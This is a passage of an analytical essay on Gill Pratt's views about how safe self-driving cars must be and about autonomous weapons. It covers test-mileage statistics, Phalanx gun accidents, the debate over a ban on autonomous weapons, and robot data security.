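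Survey experiments support the safety factor better than they support his explanation of it. In 2019 Peng Liu, Run Yang and Zhigang Xu, in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, asked 499 people whether they would accept various levels of traffic risk from either human drivers or automated cars. The automated cars had to be four to five times as safe to be equally tolerable. In 2021 Azim Shariff, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan also found that people demanded very high levels of safety, and traced this partly to a distrust of algorithms and partly to most people's belief that they drive better than average. For someone who believes that, a car that is only as good as the average driver is a step down, for reasons unrelated to empathy.

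Edmond Awad and colleagues tested blame more directly in 2020, using stories about cars in which a human and a machine share control. When only one made a mistake, people blamed that one more, whether it was the human or the machine. When both made mistakes, people blamed the machine less than the human. This is nearly the opposite of what Pratt feared, though blaming a machine in a story is different from trusting one to drive your children.

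A safety factor can also be justified rationally, and Pratt gave up that argument too easily. Kalra and Paddock report that alcohol is involved in 41% of fatal crashes. If drunk drivers cause nearly all of those crashes while driving very few of the total miles, everybody else has a death rate about 41% below average, and a car would have to be about 1.7 times as safe as the average driver to match them. A sober driver who turns down a car that is 10% safer than average may be choosing sensibly.

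### What a safety factor costs in miles

A higher standard is also harder to check. Kalra and Paddock calculate how far a car would have to go without a single death to show that it is at least as safe as people. If the chance of a death in any one mile is F, the chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − F)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, a car that was only just as safe as a human driver should have no more than a 5% chance of getting through the test by luck:

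(1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − F) ≈ 3 / F

With F at 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, n is about 275 million miles. A safety factor of k divides F by k, so it multiplies n by k. The last column is for a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph.

| Safety factor | US deaths a year at that level | Death-free miles needed | Time for 100 cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35,000 | 275 million | 12.5 years |
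| 2 | 17,500 | 550 million | 25 years |
| 5 | 7,000 | 1.4 billion | 63 years |
| 10 | 3,500 | 2.75 billion | 125 years |

These figures are optimistic, because cars safer than human drivers will often fail the test. A car twice as safe as a human driver has only a 22% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death. Even one ten times as safe fails about a quarter of the time. A developer could allow some deaths and measure the rate instead, but estimating a rate near the human one to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles and 96 deaths. By the same formula, distinguishing 34,999 deaths a year from 35,000 would require about 4.7 billion deaths, which is more than half the world's population.

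Injuries are much easier to study than deaths. American drivers have about 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so a car could show that it matches that standard by driving about 4 million miles without an injury. But a car might be excellent at avoiding small crashes and still have a rare fault that kills.

### Does delay kill?

Ackerman objected that if automated cars are even 1% safer than human drivers, we should be using them. Pratt replied that this was right "from a rational point of view" but that people aren't rational.

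Later that year, RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) quantified the objection. Kalra and her colleague David Groves modelled 500 possible futures. In one, cars that are 10% safer than the average driver go on sale in 2020, improve to about 90% safer by 2035, and save 1.1 million American lives by 2070. In another, regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect, and the cars save 580,000 lives by 2070. Early release saved more lives over the long term in every future they modelled. One reason is that the cars learn from driving, so a delay slows their improvement.

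I find this a strong argument against waiting for perfection, but it depends on somebody being able to tell when a car is 10% safer. Measuring a death rate to within 10% takes about 35 billion miles of driving, and RAND acknowledges that there is no accepted way to tell. A regulator who approves a car believing it is slightly better than a human driver may be approving one that is slightly worse. Kalra also warned that a backlash against a crash, even one caused by a fairly safe car, could "grind the industry to a halt" and lead to the most deaths of all. Pratt shares this worry, and it justifies some caution even if the public's reaction would be irrational.

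Pratt also replied that automatic braking and other forms of Guardian can save lives while driverless cars are still being tested. These systems also raise the standard that driverless cars may have to meet. Ross asked how Chauffeur could ever succeed if it had to beat a human with Guardian, and Pratt said the industry hadn't settled whether to compare it with a driver in a basic car or one with active safety systems. If Guardian prevented four fatal crashes in five, a driverless car would need a safety factor of five just to match a human driving with Guardian.

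Kalra proposed to Congress that automated cars be treated like teenage drivers, who are dangerous at first but can't improve without practice. Developers would start at low speeds, on easy roads and in good weather, and expand as the evidence came in. This would allow learning while limiting the risk from unproven cars. She also cited airbags as a warning. Inventors patented them in the 1950s, but the United States didn't require them until 1999. Thousands of people may have died for lack of them, yet the early designs, built to protect an unbelted man, could have killed someone her size.

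### How his expectations have fared

In 2017 Pratt predicted that several manufacturers would probably have level 4 cars running in specific places within a decade, and that ride services would be a good way to start. That was a good forecast, as Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, carries paying passengers in several American cities with nobody at the wheel. He was also right that level 5 was much further off, since Waymo's cars still operate only in defined service areas.

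By September 2025 Waymo had driven about 127 million miles without a human driver. According to the company's own comparison with human drivers in the same cities, its cars had about 90% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or worse, which is a safety factor of about ten for those crashes. The mileage was too low to support any firm conclusion about deaths, since the average American rate would produce only 1.4 deaths over that distance. It was less than half of the 275 million miles in the first row of the table.

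An accident in San Francisco on October 2, 2023 tested the public's tolerance. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, which General Motors owned. The robotaxi braked but hit her, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Three weeks later California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and in December 2024 GM stopped funding the robotaxi business. The human driver had fled, and the robotaxi got most of the attention, as Pratt would have expected. But the state also accused Cruise of withholding information about the dragging, so the company wasn't punished only for the robotaxi's mistake. The anger didn't extend to every robotaxi, either. Waymo opened its San Francisco service to the general public in June 2024.

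## Military autonomy, armed robots and data security

Pratt never put a number on how safe a car must be, but he did set a standard for weapons that fire by themselves: they must not make mistakes. He set it in August 2015, as he was leaving DARPA, in his interview with Defense One. The interviewer had asked what he would tell the Russian government if it wanted help with an armed ground robot that could fire without a human order. His answers to this and the next question contain five separate claims:

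- When events move at human speed, a human will be the best judge of whether to fire "for a number of years to come".
- Some defences have to act faster than people can.
- The software that detects targets for those defences must never make an error.
- Machines could save lives in war by deciding when not to shoot.
- It was too early to ban autonomous weapons, because nobody yet knew what was possible.

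Pratt's case for human control is practical. He thought the risk of a machine making a military situation much worse by mistake outweighed the benefit of letting it decide. A sentry who has a minute to think gains little from a machine that decides in a millisecond, and a wrong shot could start a battle. A more accurate robot would answer this objection, but not the objection on principle that many opponents of autonomous weapons raise. The Verge's *Should a robot decide when to kill?* quotes a 2013 United Nations report on the concern that letting robots kill people "may denigrate the value of life itself".

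### The Phalanx gun

Pratt cites Phalanx as an example of a defence that can't wait for a person. US warships have carried this radar-guided gun since 1980 as their last protection against missiles. One antenna searches for threats and a second tracks them. The gun opens fire at a range of about a mile, and newer versions shoot 75 rounds a second. A missile flying at 600 mph covers that mile in six seconds. In January 2024 the destroyer USS Gravely had to use its Phalanx to stop a Houthi missile that had got past its other defences, as The War Zone's *Phalanx CIWS Downs Houthi Missile Dangerously Close To Destroyer* reports. The strategist Peter Singer told The Verge that people can veto such systems but have only about half a second to do so.

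Pratt says Phalanx fires only at something "so fast and so small it couldn't possibly have a person in it", but the gun's criteria look less reassuring. Its computer checks whether an object is approaching, whether it could still turn and hit the ship, and whether its speed falls between two limits that the operator can adjust. It doesn't check for the radio signal that friendly aircraft use to identify themselves. The gun's designers also meant it to shoot down aircraft, and a 1999 upgrade added small boats, both of which can carry people.

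Four accidents show what can go wrong.

| Year | What the gun fired at | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1983 | A target drone | Wreckage bounced off the sea into USS Antrim and killed a civilian instructor |
| 1989 | A target drone that was already falling | Rounds from USS El Paso hit the bridge of USS Iwo Jima and killed an officer |
| 1991 | Chaff, a cloud of strips that ships release to confuse radar | Four rounds from USS Jarrett hit the battleship USS Missouri, injuring nobody |
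| 1996 | A US Navy A-6E Intruder with two people aboard | The Japanese destroyer Yugiri shot the plane down, and both crew members ejected |

The Intruder was towing a six-foot target for the Yugiri to shoot at during an exercise about 1,500 miles west of Hawaii. The War Zone's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane* gives the plane's speed as 340 knots. The towed target moved at the same speed, so speed could not distinguish the two. The gun hit the plane even though an Intruder, at about 55 feet long, could have been distinguished from the target by size.

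A Japanese navy official first suggested a mechanical problem, according to The Virginian-Pilot's *Japan Accidentally Downs U.S. Fighter* (1996). Investigators later blamed human error, because the ship's gunnery officer had ordered fire while the plane was still within the gun's range. The size of the officer's error depends on the length of the tow cable. US officials said the target was about 2.5 miles behind the plane, or 23 seconds at the plane's speed. A Japanese official said it was 100 metres behind, or just over half a second.

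The finding of human error doesn't show that Phalanx was safe. If the system really did not target anything large enough to hold a person, an officer who fired too early would not have hit anything with people aboard.

The two deaths are a different problem for Pratt, because in both cases the gun had selected an unmanned target. Better software might have detected in 1989 that the drone was already disabled. But perfect target detection would not have saved the instructor in 1983, who died because the gun hit its intended target.

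A gun can also fail by not firing. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet fired two missiles at the frigate USS Stark and killed 37 sailors. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report* records that the crew had put the ship's Phalanx gun in "standby mode". A stricter rule about what the gun may shoot makes an accident like the Yugiri's less likely and one like the Stark's more likely. Demanding no errors of either kind doesn't help an engineer choose between them.

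People don't meet Pratt's standard either. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F-18 returning from a mission after mistaking it for a missile (The Washington Times, 2025). The cruiser used long-range missiles rather than a Phalanx. Pratt's safety factor for cars would be a more useful test for a defensive gun than perfection, if the gun were compared with a ship's crew instead of a human driver.

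### Zero errors and learned software

Phalanx decides by rules that an engineer can read, but a weapon that had to tell a soldier from a farmer would probably need a learned system. Within two years of the interview, Pratt was warning that nobody can guarantee how such a system will behave. If a weapon must never make an error, and any learned system might make one, then no learned system should choose targets. Pratt did not draw this conclusion in the interview, where his example was a much older kind of machine.

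Testing can't show that the error rate is below one in a million, because that would take about three million trials without a mistake. The enemy also tries to fool weapons, a problem that cars mostly don't face. A disguise that works once can work again the next day, so a low error rate in tests may be a poor predictor of the error rate in a war.

Perhaps Pratt used "never" loosely, to mean very strict quality control. A weapon that relies on machine learning might then meet that standard one day, but somebody would have to decide how many mistakes are acceptable, and Pratt didn't suggest a figure.

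### Deciding when not to shoot

Pratt pointed out that people make many mistakes in war when they fear for their lives. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, has developed this idea further. He told Defense One (*Will DARPA's Disaster Robots Ever Go to War?*, 2015) that robots might follow the laws of war better than human soldiers do. A robot has no life to lose, so it can go closer and wait longer to make sure a target isn't a civilian. Arkin's proposed "ethical governor" is a set of programmed rules that would stop a robot from taking an unlawful shot.

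Arkin's robot would still do the shooting, but Pratt's remark also fits a machine that leaves the trigger to a soldier and only blocks bad shots, much as Guardian leaves the steering to the driver. This version is easier to defend because a device that can only prevent shots will never kill anyone the soldier would have spared. It could therefore do some good even if it failed to block most bad shots.

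However, the device might wrongly block a shot in self-defence, and a soldier might die as a result. An army that expected this might switch the device off. Soldiers who trusted it too much might also fire at doubtful targets and rely on it to do the checking.

### What counts as a human decision

It isn't always obvious when a human has decided to fire. The Verge describes Harpy, an Israeli drone that flies to an area, circles until it detects an enemy radar signal, and attacks the source. A person chooses the area, but nobody approves the particular radar. Circling is slow enough to consult a human, so Pratt's rule would seem to require that, but a radar crew can switch off within seconds, which leaves little time for approval.

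The US Defense Department's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons, number 3000.09, defines them as weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. It calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which need not mean that a person approves each shot. It allowed crewed ships and bases to use automatic defences under human supervision against attacks too fast for people to handle, but those defences could not select humans as targets. Pratt's position is similar, and he cited the directive when he discussed Phalanx. The department revised the directive in January 2023 but kept the phrase about appropriate levels of judgment.

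A person can also approve every strike and still leave most of the judgment to a machine. In the US-Israeli war on Iran that began in February 2026, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, Maven, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds, although many people were working in parallel. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) describes reports citing US officials that attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its own findings by late November. Outlook India (September 2026) reports that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. Outdated intelligence could have misled planners without AI, but planners have less time to notice that it is outdated when strikes are approved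 so quickly.

### The call for a ban

A month before Pratt's interview, AI and robotics researchers published the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015), which called for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking also signed it. The signatories worried mainly about how cheap such weapons would be, and wrote little about whether they would make mistakes. Unlike nuclear weapons, an armed quadcopter that hunts for people of a certain description needs no rare materials. If one major power developed such weapons, the signatories thought, others would follow, prices would fall, and terrorists, dictators and warlords would get them. They also feared a public backlash against AI as a whole.

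Toby Walsh, an AI researcher who helped publish the letter, argued that bans can work even when the technology is easy to make. In The Conversation's *Open letter we must stop killer robots before they are built*, he gave the example of blinding lasers, which a UN protocol outlawed before any army had used them in battle. Eye surgeons still use similar lasers, but no arms manufacturer sells blinding lasers. Walsh accepted that a ban wouldn't stop terrorists, but thought it would force them to build their own weapons instead of buying them.

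Pratt told Defense One that discussing the technology was fine but refusing to work on it was wrong. He said people first needed to learn what it could do, including how many lethal errors it could prevent, and could then choose not to use it, as they had with biological weapons. He also called a ban impractical and said the demand for one was based on "an emotional fear of a far future thing".

The ban on blinding lasers gives his view some support. Walsh himself says in The Conversation's *We should not dismiss the dangers of killer robots so quickly* that China and the United States had developed these lasers before the ban, so governments knew what they were giving up. Biological weapons are a less helpful example, because the 1972 convention bans developing them as well as using them.

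Pratt was less convincing about the timing. The signatories had said that the weapons were feasible within years, not decades. The computer scientist Stuart Russell (2022) later wrote that they already existed, that some armies were using them, and that more than a dozen countries were working on highly capable versions.

Pratt also didn't answer the argument about cheap weapons. More research might make a weapon better at sparing civilians, but a dictator would not become more willing to spare them as a result. Pratt raised a similar worry when he said he was more concerned about countries that care less about errors than the United States does. American quality control does not restrain those countries. A treaty might not either if they refused to sign it, but it could at least make the weapons harder for them to buy.

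The two sides agreed about Phalanx. When a critic of the letter cited the gun as proof that autonomous weapons were already in use, Walsh replied that it was defensive and that the proposed ban would not cover it. Pratt's distinction may be better, because it depends on whether the target contains people. Walsh also describes a South Korean sentry gun that guards a border, which makes it defensive in the ordinary sense, but has an automatic mode that can kill an intruder up to four kilometres away.

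The UN has held talks on an autonomous weapons treaty since 2014. In 2022, Russell counted 30 countries in favour of a ban, with the United States and Russia opposed. The UN secretary-general later called for a binding treaty by 2026. In December 2024, the General Assembly voted 166 to 3 to hold further consultations; Russia voted against.

### Was the Robotics Challenge a weapons programme?

Some critics thought Pratt's contest, the DARPA Robotics Challenge, was helping to build autonomous weapons. Mark Gubrud, a physicist who first proposed a ban on such weapons in 1988, went to the contest's trials in December 2013 to warn spectators. He told The Verge that DARPA talked about disaster response but "everybody knows what the real interest is", namely robots that could replace soldiers in urban combat. DARPA's director, Arati Prabhakar, acknowledged that the agency was part of the Defense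 Department and invested in technology it thought would matter for national security.

Pratt acknowledged that the work had military uses. He told Thielman that robots do dull, dirty and dangerous jobs, and that the same technology serves all three. He gave military supply as an example, saying that keeping one American soldier overseas cost between $750,000 and $1 million, largely because moving goods safely through dangerous places is hard. He also welcomed Google's decision to develop the Atlas robot, which several teams used, only for civilian customers. But he expected that commercial production would lower prices and that specialised versions of such technology would return to the military, as had happened with cellphones.

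This answers the charge that DARPA was secretly building robot soldiers, but not the worry that others could use the results to build them. For example, the contest's robots had to work over an unreliable radio link, and a robot that keeps working when its link fails is useful both inside a damaged reactor and on a battlefield where the enemy is jamming the radio. Doug Stephen, an engineer on the IHMC team, told The Verge that "absolutely anything" can become a weapon.

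The humanoid form is less of a concern. Pratt described the robots as laboratory prototypes with very little physical power, and Arkin told Defense One that the contest's flat, well-mapped course was easy compared with real terrain. A small drone carrying explosives is a cheap robot weapon and can fly over obstacles that a humanoid would have to climb.

### Cameras, microphones and shared software

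Pratt was more worried about what robots would see and hear. "The danger is not in the legs," he told Defense One, but in the camera and the microphone. He wanted a robot to help him in old age, but he didn't want everything it saw in his home to become public, and he didn't know how to prevent that. Soldiers would have the same problem if an enemy could watch through their robots. He added that people already carry phones into the most private places and trust somebody else to check the phones' software.

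Pratt also worried "a great deal" about malware. In cloud robotics, an infection can spread from robot to robot the same way a new skill does. DARPA had looked at ways to vary the software from machine to machine so that one attack would not work on all of them.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 10,000 robots run the same program and that attackers have a 1% chance each year of finding a way into it. They would capture an average of 100 robots a year, but in practice they would get none in most years and all 10,000 in a bad one. If the robots instead ran 100 different programs, each with an independent 1% risk, the average would still be 100 robots a year. The chance of at least one break-in each year would rise to 63%, but most break-ins would be small, and attackers would almost never capture the whole fleet. However, maintaining 100 programs would be expensive, and a skill learned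 by one robot would be harder to pass to the rest.

During a simulated round of the Challenge, DARPA kept each team's software separate so malicious code could only hurt the team that wrote it. Pratt said this would not be possible in a real emergency, because machines and people from many organisations have to work together. Somebody would have to check who the helpers were, and he thought an insider was much harder to defend against.

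He had a firmer rule for cars. At the 2017 hearing of the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, Frank Pallone, a Democratic congressman, raised the danger of hackers taking over brakes and steering. Pratt replied that a car's safety functions must not depend on a wireless network. He said the car should carry everything it needs to be safe and use the network only to run more efficiently.

Later in the hearing he called communication between vehicles critically important, because a car could use its neighbours' sensors to see around a blind corner. That is a safety benefit, so it is in some tension with his rule. The two are compatible if the car remains safe when the messages stop, which means it can't rely on a warning to take the corner faster. It would also have to remain safe if it received a false message that the road was clear.

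The rule protects a car from a lost connection better than from malware. Carmakers can send new software to their cars over the same network, and an infected update could change the braking program. The brakes would still work without a connection, as Pratt wanted, but they would follow the attacker's instructions.
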